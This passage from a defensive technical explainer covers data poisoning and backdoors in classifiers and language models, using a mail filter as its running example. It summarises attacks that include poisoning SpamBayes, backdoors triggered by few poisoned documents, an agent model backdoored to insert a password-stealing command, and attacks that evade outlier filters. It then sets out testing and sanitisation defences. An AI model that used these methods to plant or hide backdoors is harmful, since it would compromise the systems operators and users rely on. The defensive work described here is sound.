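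T is the clean training data, P is the poison, and V is a set of clean validation examples. The model's parameters are w, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the correct labels. The defender solves the inner problem by training on both T and P, without knowing which examples are poisoned, and obtains the parameters ŵ. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing P, within a budget, so that the trained model does as badly as possible on V. The attacker rarely has the operator's own test messages, so V is usually a substitute set that the attacker has collected.

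A model with a single parameter, w, shows how the two levels interact. Suppose training minimizes the average squared distance between w and the training values, which sets w to their mean. If 99 clean examples have the value 0 and the attacker adds one with the value x, training gives w = x/100. If the validation examples are also 0, the validation loss is (x/100)², so the attacker picks the largest x that passes the operator's checks.

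Real classifiers rarely have such a simple formula for ŵ, so the attacker has to work out how the whole trained model would respond to each small change in the poison. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can. The attacker usually leads, but a defender who expects poison can also move first.

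### Early results on spam filters and support vector machines

For one spam filter the attacker's problem turned out to be easy. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), studied SpamBayes, a free program that had over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a spam score based on how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

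> H × s / (H × s + S × h)

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. One word's score does not depend on another's, and raising any word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The attacker therefore needs no search, and can simply fill spam with every word that might appear in legitimate mail, as in the attack described earlier.

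In a training set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message has a spam score of 0.05. If 101 poisoned messages containing the word join the spam, its score rises to 0.83. The same poisoning raises the score of a more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and ten spam messages, only from 0.02 to 0.18. Poisoning most affects the scores of unusual words, such as names and jargon, which often make a message recognisable as legitimate.

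Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on the SpamBayes spam filter, using a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages at a time, half of them spam, and let the attacker write the body of each poisoned message but not its header. Poisoning about 1% of the training set (101 messages) with a list of 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary did less damage, because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

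The 1% figure understates the attack because each poisoned message was very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the poison contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker controlled about 86% of the training data by word count. A cap on message length would have made this attack much harder. An operator who draws a curve for a text classifier should record the poison's share of the words as well as its share of the messages.

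SpamBayes also has a third label, "unsure", for messages with scores between 0.15 and 0.9. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as a false positive, since the user still has to sort it by hand. A filter that marked everything unsure would produce no false positives but would leave the user to sort every message. An operator whose classifier can abstain therefore needs a limit on abstentions as well as errors.

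Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier for which finding a damaging training image requires a search. They trained support vector machines to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images and 500 validation images. They gave an ordinary image the wrong label and calculated how slightly changing each pixel would move the trained boundary. They then changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the validation loss, retrained, and repeated this until the loss stopped rising. In one case, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

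In Biggio and colleagues' example runs, a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling an image without altering it, which was the attack's starting point, raised the error much less. With more crafted images, the error averaged over several runs rose steadily with the poisoning rate, though it varied a lot between runs. The training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it, and the attackers knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call that knowledge generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case.

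### Neural networks

Both results are old, and neither carries over directly to the neural networks that now do most classification. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The solution shifts smoothly as one training point moves, so the attacker can calculate the effect of a change in the poison. Training a neural network can end in many different solutions, and calculating how all its parameters would respond takes far more computation. Many early attacks also made their poisoned examples one at a time, which is impractical when poisoning a dataset requires thousands of them.

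Lu, Kamath and Yu's 2022 attack avoids the second difficulty by training a separate network to produce tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once, but it still did only modest damage. A follow-up, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), found that the attacks were poorly designed and that something about classifiers also limits what a small amount of poison can do.

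Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction, and the limit arises because training stops only when these pushes cancel out. To make training end at particular damaged parameters, the attacker needs poison that cancels the clean data's push away from them. In the one-parameter model above, a single extreme value can push as hard as the attacker likes, so any amount of poison is enough. In logistic regression with two categories, one example can contribute at most about 0.28 to the cancellation. If the clean data's average push, measured in the same way, is 0.14, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 poisoned examples for every clean one, or a third of the combined dataset, however the poison is designed. An attack on a neural network must also reach a similar threshold, but reaching it may not be enough.

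The threshold applies to one set of damaged parameters, and an attacker may accept a less damaging set that needs less poison. Lu and colleagues therefore also designed a better attack. It starts from chosen damaged parameters and searches for poison whose pushes come as close as possible to cancelling those of the clean data. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. In this work, "3%" means three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are widely used image classifiers, and CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs.

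| Model and images | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 |

A 13.73-point drop in accuracy raises ResNet-18's error rate from about 5% to about 19%, which many services could not tolerate. However, the attackers knew the model's design and had the clean training data. Some of the poison also contained pixel values outside the range of the clean images, which an operator can check for with one line of code. When Lu and colleagues restricted the MNIST poison to that range, the accuracy loss at 3% poisoning fell from about 23 points to about 11 for logistic regression, and from 9.55 to 5.87 for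 the convolutional network.

In 2022 Cinà and colleagues thought it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could do significant damage to deep networks in practice. They objected that successful attacks often let the attacker alter a large part of the training set. The 2023 results weaken that objection, since poisoning 3% of the data was enough, but those attacks relied on knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get.

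A more recent attack changes only the order of the training data. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an experiment in which the attacker chose which examples the network would see first. This modestly lowered accuracy on MNIST over the training period, but the network continued to learn. Controlling the order requires access to the training program, so the risk comes more from contractors and insiders than from users. A hash of an unordered collection of examples would not reveal the change, so the training record should also include the order.

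### Realistic attackers in federated learning

The poisoning rate matters even more in federated learning, where laboratory tests have often assumed that the attacker controls a fifth of all participants. For a mail filter trained on 100,000 phones, the attacker would have to keep 20,000 compromised phones enrolled and sending updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, examined indiscriminate attacks with the much smaller shares that an attacker could plausibly control in a large commercial system. It concluded that federated learning was highly robust under these conditions, even with simple defences that need little computation.

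Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the 100,000 phones that train a shared model, or 0.1%, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each training round. On average, one compromised phone takes part in a round, and in about 37% of rounds none does. If the server simply averages the updates, that one phone can still wreck the model by multiplying its update by 1,000. If the server limits the size of every update, the phone has about a thousandth of the influence on the result, and the other phones can undo the damage in later rounds.

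The conclusion depends on the number of participants and on how hard it is to enrol. If ten hospitals train a classifier together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants and takes part in every round. Where phones are the participants, somebody who can easily register fake ones may control a larger share than would be plausible if each phone had to be real. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues supports the conclusion for attacks on overall accuracy, but not for backdoors.

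### Slow and expensive models

A contractor who trains a model for a client has little to gain from ruining its accuracy, because the client would notice when testing it. The contractor can make the model slow instead. Cinà and colleagues describe sponge poisoning as a way to increase a model's delay. The attacker changes the training so that the finished model needs more computation to give the same answers. Many specialised processors save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an ordinary neural network produces many zeros as it runs. A sponge-poisoned network produces fewer, so the processor can skip less work. On hardware that never skips zeros, the attack should have little effect.

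A fairly small slowdown can cause a long delay. Suppose one of the mail filter's servers takes 20 milliseconds per message, so it can handle 180,000 an hour, and 150,000 arrive in the busiest hour. After sponge poisoning it takes 30 milliseconds per message and can handle only 120,000 an hour. By the end of the busiest hour 30,000 messages are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Clean accuracy is still 99%. If the server draws 100 watts, the energy per message rises from 2 joules to 3.

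The operator can catch this before deployment by running the old and new versions on the same messages and hardware, and comparing time and energy as well as accuracy. The messages should be the same because outsiders can also slow a healthy model by sending it inputs that take unusually long to process. Vassilev and colleagues list these energy-latency attacks as a threat to availability that requires only the ability to send inputs. If only a few strange messages take longer than usual, the model is probably not the cause.

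### Calibration

A filter can stay within all these limits and still be unreliable if its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated filter reports 90% confidence, for example, it is right about 90% of the time. The operator can check calibration by grouping the test messages by confidence and measuring the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

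Suppose the filter has an average confidence of 99.8% on 9,000 of the test messages and classifies 8,982 of them correctly. On the other 1,000, its average confidence is 91.8% and it classifies 918 correctly, so confidence matches accuracy in both groups. After poisoning, it gets the same messages right, but its average confidence on the second group rises to 99.8%. Accuracy has not changed, and the expected calibration error is only 0.8 points because the second group is small. Within that group, however, the filter is overconfident by eight points, and any program that deletes mail above 99% confidence will now delete legitimate messages. The operator should check each group separately and keep the original groups, because regrouping the messages by their new confidence could merge the two groups and hide the change.

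The attack on SpamBayes damaged its scores in a similar way. The poison raised the scores of legitimate mail and, to some extent, those of spam, so the fixed boundaries at 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separated the classes as they had before. Nelson and colleagues tried choosing new boundaries from the poisoned data. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, which is the error users hate most. But with 1% poison it marked almost all spam as unsure, because the new boundaries could not restore the information that the scores had lost.

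### Drift across repeated retraining

Operators retrain classifiers as conditions change, and an attacker can disguise poisoned data as ordinary change. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors for attacks on industrial plants. As a plant ages, its sensor readings drift, so engineers often retrain the detector on recent readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept them, so that it then misses the real attack.

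A cautious operator might reject any weekly version of the mail filter whose false-positive rate is more than 0.05 percentage points above the previous one. An attacker who raises the rate by 0.04 points a week always passes this check. After a year the rate has risen from 0.1% to 2.18%, and the filter blocks 21,800 legitimate messages a day. The operator should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one, and apply the absolute limits as well as the limits on change.

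User feedback may worsen the drift. Nelson and colleagues note that a typical user rarely, if ever, looks in the spam folder. Once the filter blocks a sender's mail, fewer people see it and report it as legitimate, so the next week's training data contains less evidence that the sender is legitimate. The error can persist after the attacker stops. An operator can counter this by delivering a small random sample of blocked mail with a warning and asking users to label it, although some users will receive real spam.

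### Prediction sets

Some classifiers give a set of possible labels instead of one label and a confidence. The mail filter could return "spam", "legitimate" or both, and staff or users would decide about messages given both labels. Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier and builds these sets so that they contain the correct label at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%.

1. The operator sets aside 1,000 labelled messages for calibration, which the classifier has not trained on.
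2. For each one, the operator computes an error score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. The operator sorts the scores and takes the 901st smallest as the threshold. The position is 90% of 1,001, rounded up.
4. For a new message, the filter includes every label whose error score would be no higher than the threshold.

The promise holds on average, even for a poor classifier, if the calibration messages and the new messages come from the same distribution. If an attacker poisons the training data but not the calibration data, the sets still contain the correct label 90% of the time, but more of them contain both labels. Because the promise holds only on average, the clinic's letters could all be among the 10% that the filter gets wrong.

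Poisoning the calibration data breaks the method more directly. If the attacker adds 111 messages with error scores close to 1, the threshold moves to the 1,001st smallest of 1,111 scores, which is one of the attacker's. The filter then returns both labels for nearly every message, which makes it useless even though its sets almost always contain the right answer. Reducing coverage takes more messages. If the attacker adds 500 very easy ones, the threshold falls to the 851st smallest honest score, and coverage drops from 90% to about 85%.

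*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2025) proposes a method that limits both kinds of damage. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and bases the error score on the classifiers' votes. A poisoned training example can affect only the classifier trained on its part. The method also splits the calibration data, builds one prediction set from each part, and keeps a label only if it appears in a majority of the sets.

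If there are 11 calibration parts and "spam" appears in eight of the sets, an attacker has to change three sets to remove it from the final answer. Two poisoned calibration messages can change at most two sets, so they cannot remove it. The same method of counting gives the number of sets an attacker would have to change to add a wrong label. The guarantee therefore covers both of the method's possible failures, losing the correct label and producing sets too large to be useful.

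In experiments on images, the method kept its promised coverage on clean data and still gave useful prediction sets. One drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. The guarantee also fails when the attacker can place examples in most of the parts. In the attack on the clinic, 10,000 false reports scattered at random would land in all of 100 training parts. Assigning all of an account's reports to the same part would not help much, since the attacker has 1,000 accounts. The method suits an operator who expects a handful of bad examples better than one who lets anybody contribute.

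### Telling poisoning from ordinary faults

Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance measures can usually reveal availability poisoning because it degrades performance so much. They add that preventing the damage is better than finding it during testing or use. A change in a measure doesn't identify its cause, since ordinary faults can produce the same symptoms.

| Failure | Signal | Harmless cause with the same signal | Check |
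|---|---|---|---|
| Too many false positives | Users rescue more mail from the spam folder | A large sender has changed its template | Retrain without the latest reports and compare |
| Falling accuracy | More errors on the hand-labelled messages | Spam has changed, or staff have labelled a batch badly | Test the old version on the same messages and relabel a sample |
| Sponge poisoning | More time and energy per message | Longer messages, a busy server or a software update | Run both versions on identical messages and hardware |
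| Poor calibration | Confidence and accuracy differ within a group | The mix of mail has changed | Compare the groups on old and new test messages |
| Slow drift | A steady gap from a fixed older version | Users' habits have changed | Look for the sources whose removal stops the drift |
| Unreliable prediction sets | Sets grow, or miss the correct label too often | New kinds of mail, or a bad calibration sample | Rebuild the sets with fresh, hand-labelled messages |

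Some of these signals come from users, so an attacker can manipulate them too. An attacker could use a thousand accounts to move ordinary spam out of the spam folder, which would make it look as if the filter had a false-positive problem. An operator who responded by loosening the filter would let in more spam. Staff should read a random sample of the moved messages before changing the filter.

The checks can show that a particular batch of reports caused the damage without showing that anyone intended it. A confused user who marks every newsletter as spam damages the filter in the same way as a saboteur, and the operator has to remove the reports in either case.

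## Testing for wrong decisions that overall accuracy hides

The mail filter's operator deploys a new version if it gets enough of the 10,000 hand-labelled messages right. A poisoned filter can pass this test because the mail it gets wrong is rare in the test set or missing from it.

### Failures in small groups

Suppose hospitals send 0.1% of all mail, and a poisoned filter gets every one of their messages wrong. The test set contains about ten of those messages. If nothing else changes, the filter's score drops from 9,900 to about 9,890, and accuracy falls from 99% to 98.9%. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance from one random test set to another, is

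> √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. The operator could see a fall of that size just by drawing a different 10,000 messages. Meanwhile, the filter makes at least 1,000 wrong decisions a day about hospital mail. The separate limit on false positives doesn't help either. Ten more false positives among 5,000 legitimate test messages raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the limit is 0.5%.

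Errors in one group can never lower accuracy by more than the group's share of the test set. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) applies this bound to a classifier that recognises vehicles by sound. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, and relabelling 48 of them as cars led the classifier to misclassify about 96% of trucks as cars. Dahme reports that overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, which is odd, because misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by over two points unless the clean model was already bad at recognising them. The bound holds whatever happened in the experiment, because it is simple arithmetic.

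Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much damage an attacker can confine to one group. They grouped examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. They then added wrongly labelled examples of one group to the training data, matching the number of genuine examples in that group. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit groups in each dataset, with losses in percentage points.

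| Task | Clean accuracy before the attack | Poisoned examples per group | Accuracy lost in the group | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Opinions in film reviews (IMDB) | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Chance inflates these averages somewhat, because the researchers picked the worst groups by the damage they measured on the test set. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups were much easier to attack than others, even when the attacker used stronger methods, so an average over all groups reveals little about any one of them.

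Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences for learners that decide about each group using only that group's examples. If 1,000 honest reports mark hospital mail as legitimate and an attacker adds 1,000 that mark it as spam, such a learner cannot distinguish the honest reports from the false ones. In general, if n training examples come from k groups, an attacker needs to add at most n/k examples to push below one half the probability that the learner produces the model it would have learned from clean data. With 1,000,000 reports and 1,000 groups, the attacker needs at most 1,000 false reports, which 100 accounts would normally file in a week.

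Real classifiers share information between groups, so the theorem may not fully apply to them. No group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for every genuine one. The theorem also covers only defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully labelled validation set could expose such an attack, if the people building the set know which groups to include.

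### Backdoors and the attack success rate

A backdoor need not lower measured accuracy if none of the test inputs contains the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who accepts a contractor's model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed figure. The paper's backdoored street-sign classifier would have passed this test because it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, but it read stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

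In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) show mathematically why clean accuracy barely changes. In their simple model with two categories, a little poison shifts the boundary so that the classifier does slightly better on one category and slightly worse on the other. To a first approximation, these changes cancel, leaving a change in overall accuracy proportional to the square of the poisoned share. For a share of 1%, that square is 0.0001. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses a different mathematical model, in which clean accuracy and the success of the attack depend on separate quantities, so measuring one does not reveal the other.

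The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing inputs from other categories that the model puts in the attacker's chosen category. Targeted poisoning has no trigger, so researchers usually repeat the attack and count how often the model misclassifies the input the attacker chose. The attack success rate can be interpreted only alongside clean accuracy and the same measurement without the trigger. For example, the operator could test 1,000 fraudulent messages on four versions of the filter, first unchanged and then with a suspect phrase in the footer.

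| Clean accuracy | Fraud delivered without the phrase | Fraud delivered with the phrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 3% | The phrase has little or no effect |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | The phrase is a trigger |
| 98% | 96% | 97% | The filter misses this kind of fraud anyway |
| 75% | 40% | 45% | The filter is badly damaged in general |

The third filter's 97% has nothing to do with a backdoor. Similarly, Dahme's second experiment added a small patch to the poisoned truck recordings as a trigger. The classifier classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the errors came entirely from the wrong labels.

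*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) gives a similar warning about systems that look up documents before answering. On two sets of questions, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 5% and 19% of the time with no poison. One poisoned passage raised those figures to 72% and 80%. Without the unpoisoned figures, an evaluator would blame the attack for some answers the system would have given anyway.

### Attacks outside their original settings

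A high attack success rate in a paper may depend on the conditions of the experiment. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four attacks on image classifiers 100 times each. In settings close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. They then changed one condition at a time. When they trained the classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped images, which is common practice, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the image that the attacker wanted misclassified cut the first attack's success rate to 7%.

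"Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?" introduced a benchmark that compares attacks under the same conditions. In one test, the attacker could poison 500 images, or 1% of the training set, and the defender trained a network from scratch. Five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time.

These are old results about images, and they were only partly reassuring even at the time. An attacker who can try again at every weekly retraining may accept a 26% chance of success. Schwarzschild and colleagues also held the poisoned share at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend in the attacks' success. They concluded that a percentage alone is a poor measure of the attacker's budget.

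### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

The strongest evidence for counting poisoned examples is the October 2025 study of language models mentioned earlier, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

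When finished models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success also depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

A likely reason is that clean data contains no trigger and so does nothing to contradict the backdoor. The formula for the spam filter SpamBayes, given earlier, shows the effect in a much simpler classifier. Suppose an attacker invents a word and puts it in k messages labelled legitimate. The word appears nowhere else, so its spam score before smoothing is

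> H × 0 / (H × 0 + S × k) = 0

however many other messages the filter trains on. Smoothing pulls the scores of rare words back towards neutral, so the attacker needs several messages, but that number does not grow with the dataset.

Every honest report about hospital mail contradicts the false ones, so the attacker needs more poison as honest reports accumulate. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples for a backdoor, but not for an attack on a subgroup or on overall accuracy.

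An operator should limit the number of reports any one party can supply, rather than that party's percentage of the training data. A limit of 0.01% allows 100 reports in a dataset of 1,000,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 10,000,000, but the attacker may need no more poison for the larger dataset. The limit on reports should cover everything still in the training set, because 25 reports a week add up to 250 in ten weeks if the operator keeps old data. It should also apply to sets of accounts that seem to belong together, since an attacker with 1,000 accounts can stay under any reasonable limit per account.

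### Later tests, including on a classifier

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to run commands on a user's computer. They planted a backdoor that made the model add a hidden command to steal passwords once the date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the backdoor worked, but their share of the training data did not. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, which is three times the earlier figure. Chance also affected the results near this threshold. In one case, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

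The closest case to the mail filter is in Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle fine-tuned a small language model to classify requests as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. Adding 10 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 1.7%, and adding 25 gave 100%. Clean accuracy was 95.7% with 25 poisoned examples, the same as with none. A larger model was easier to attack, and 15 examples were enough. Lelle never varied the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set mattered.

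Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed and added clean ones, which in some cases made the poison's effect stronger. This happened when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but the effect almost disappeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions. Adding poisoned files sometimes lowered the attack success rate in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), because small models could not represent so many different files accurately.

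The share of poison may still matter somewhat. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, a smaller share requires a stronger trigger. If the share falls to a hundredth of what it was, a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, but a model that learns its own features needs one only about three times as strong. In their image experiments, feature-learning models also needed weaker triggers. Adding clean data would then make a backdoor harder to plant or easier to see, but the benefit would be small for the money spent.

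The figure of 250 does not carry over to classifiers. Those poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than most emails. A classifier also only has to learn a change of category and often trains on the same examples several times, which could lower the number of poisoned examples needed, though a complicated trigger could raise it. The mail filter's operator needs to find the number by experiment.

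### A test procedure

The operator can run the following tests on each new version before deploying it.

1. Build a test set from data that outsiders cannot influence. Trusted staff should collect and label the messages, keep them out of training and record their hashes.
2. Test important groups separately. If the filter makes no errors on ten hospital messages, its true error rate for hospital mail could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. With 300 messages and no errors, the upper limit is about 1%. A random sample would need about 300,000 messages to include 300 from hospitals, so staff should seek them out. They should also test groups that a program finds by similarity, since attackers can choose their targets that way.
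3. Compare the new version with the previous one on the same messages, and read every message on which they disagree. Suppose the new version corrects 20 old errors and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy has fallen by only 0.1 points, but someone who reads the 30 new errors may notice that ten concern hospitals.
4. Make changes that should not matter, such as adding an odd footer or a reference number, and count how many decisions flip. Include fraudulent messages, because the attacker probably wants those to get through. Run the same inputs through the previous version for comparison.
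5. Plant a harmless backdoor in a private copy of the filter, using different numbers of poisoned examples, and have staff who do not know the trigger look for it. This gives an estimate of how many examples an attack needs and shows whether the search can find one.

Testing many groups will produce false alarms. If the operator checks 200 healthy groups with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten will look suspicious. Staff should collect fresh messages from those groups and test again before blaming anyone.

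The previous version is a poor comparison if it was already poisoned or if the operator has also changed the training method. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean model in the same way, leaving out the poisoned conversations. Scores on one benchmark fell by six to eight points in some of the poisoned models, but they fell by a similar amount in the clean model, so the poison did not cause the drop. The mail filter's operator could similarly train a version on only its most trusted sources, though differences in the data unrelated to poisoning would also change some decisions.

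The search for unexpected sensitivity works best when the operator can guess roughly what the trigger looks like. Lelle's trigger cited an RFC, a numbered internet standard. The model also responded to other RFC references 96% of the time on average, but to similar citations of other standards only 17% of the time. When the test phrases included some close to the trigger, Lelle's detector separated all the poisoned models from the clean ones. Without such phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned models with no false alarms. One of the detector's two measures failed entirely on a different trigger made of ordinary words.

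A computer can also search for a trigger by adjusting an input until the model's decisions change. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes such a search for models that match images to text. The triggers it reconstructed worked 95% of the time on average with 1,000 sample images, but only 60% with 100. On one dataset, the rate fell from 84% to 1%. An operator with only a few samples could therefore easily miss a backdoor. Looking inside the model, which a later section covers, may help to narrow the search.

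### What a clean result allows the operator to conclude

If the filter makes no errors on 300 hospital messages, the operator can conclude that its error rate on similar messages is probably below 1%. This conclusion doesn't apply to other groups, or to hospital messages that differ a lot from the sample.

A search that finds no trigger rules out only the phrases tested. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, so testing a million of them covers one in a million. Coverage is better if the model also responds to phrases similar to the trigger, as Lelle's did, but the operator can't know in advance whether it will.

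Backdoors that come from poisoned data may be detectable in theory. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. Triggers with more pieces took more poisoned examples to plant, and with ten pieces most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A defender whose examples were correctly labelled as containing the trigger or not needed about as many to learn to recognise it as the attacker needed to plant it. The result shows that detection is possible, but it isn't easy because an operator doesn't normally have such labels.

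Hidden wrong decisions are harder to find by testing when a dishonest contractor controls the whole training process. Seddik and Seddik cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone can plant undetectable backdoors in sufficiently expressive models. If the operator doesn't trust the contractor, passing these tests is not enough reason to accept the model.

The operator should therefore report which groups staff tested, how many messages they used, which changes they tried and what the filter did. The operator should not claim that the filter has no backdoor. The results apply only to the version staff tested, so the operator has to repeat the tests after the next weekly retraining.

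## Removing suspect data and training robustly

No test can rule out hidden wrong decisions, so the operator should also try to keep poison from influencing the filter. One way is sanitisation, removing or relabelling suspect reports before training. Another is to train the filter so that a few bad reports cannot change it much, even if nobody finds them.

### How many clean reports a detector removes

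Suppose attackers filed 1,000 of a week's 1,000,000 reports. A detector flags 95% of the poisoned reports (its recall) and 1% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate), and the operator removes everything it flags.

| | Poisoned reports | Clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 8.7% of the removed reports are poisoned, because clean reports outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to one. If the attacker had filed 10,000 poisoned reports, as in the attack on the clinic, the same detector would remove 9,500 of them along with 9,900 clean reports, so almost half of the removed reports would be poisoned. In a week without an attack, it would remove 10,000 clean reports. The operator doesn't know whether there was an attack or how large it was, so it can't work out from the detector's recall and false-positive rate how many of the removed reports are poisoned.

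The 50 poisoned reports that remain are far too few to lower overall accuracy, but they may be enough for a backdoor, which took only 25 in Lelle's small classifier.

### Outlier filters

The simplest detectors look for examples that differ from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Each scored the training examples in its own way and discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. The five scores were:

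- the distance from the average example of the same class
- that distance measured only along the line joining the averages of the two classes
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison
- the part of the example that the main patterns in the dataset cannot reproduce
- the distance to the fifth-nearest training example.

The attackers added three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones and designed them to get past all five filters. The defender then applied one filter and trained a linear support vector machine on what was left.

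| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The last two rows come from only one of the study's three attacks. For those two datasets, earlier work had proved that some of these filters limit the damage when there is little poison.

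The filters failed on the other datasets partly because they learned what was normal from data that already contained the poison. Poisoned examples in a group can make one another look normal. They also may not have a high loss once the model has trained on them, so discarding the examples with the highest loss may not remove them.

Koh and colleagues gave the attackers the clean training data, the test set and the details of the defender's training, which a real attacker would rarely have. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts that might not form a sentence, so a person reading them could have noticed something wrong. The older attacks in the study, whose designers had not considered defences, all failed to get past the filters. An outlier filter is therefore still worth running against an attacker who has not planned for one. These are old results about linear classifiers,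 and researchers have since tested other kinds of detector on neural networks.

### Testing the effect of each report

The reject-on-negative-impact test measures how a report affects the filter rather than how unusual the report looks. The operator trains a small filter on some trusted messages, trains it again with one new report added, and compares the two versions on other trusted messages. If the second version does clearly worse, the operator rejects the report.

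Nelson and colleagues proposed this test in their 2008 study of SpamBayes. It caught the spam stuffed with dictionary words, because a single such message noticeably damaged a small filter. It failed against an attack aimed at one particular future message, because that attack did little harm to the messages in the comparison.

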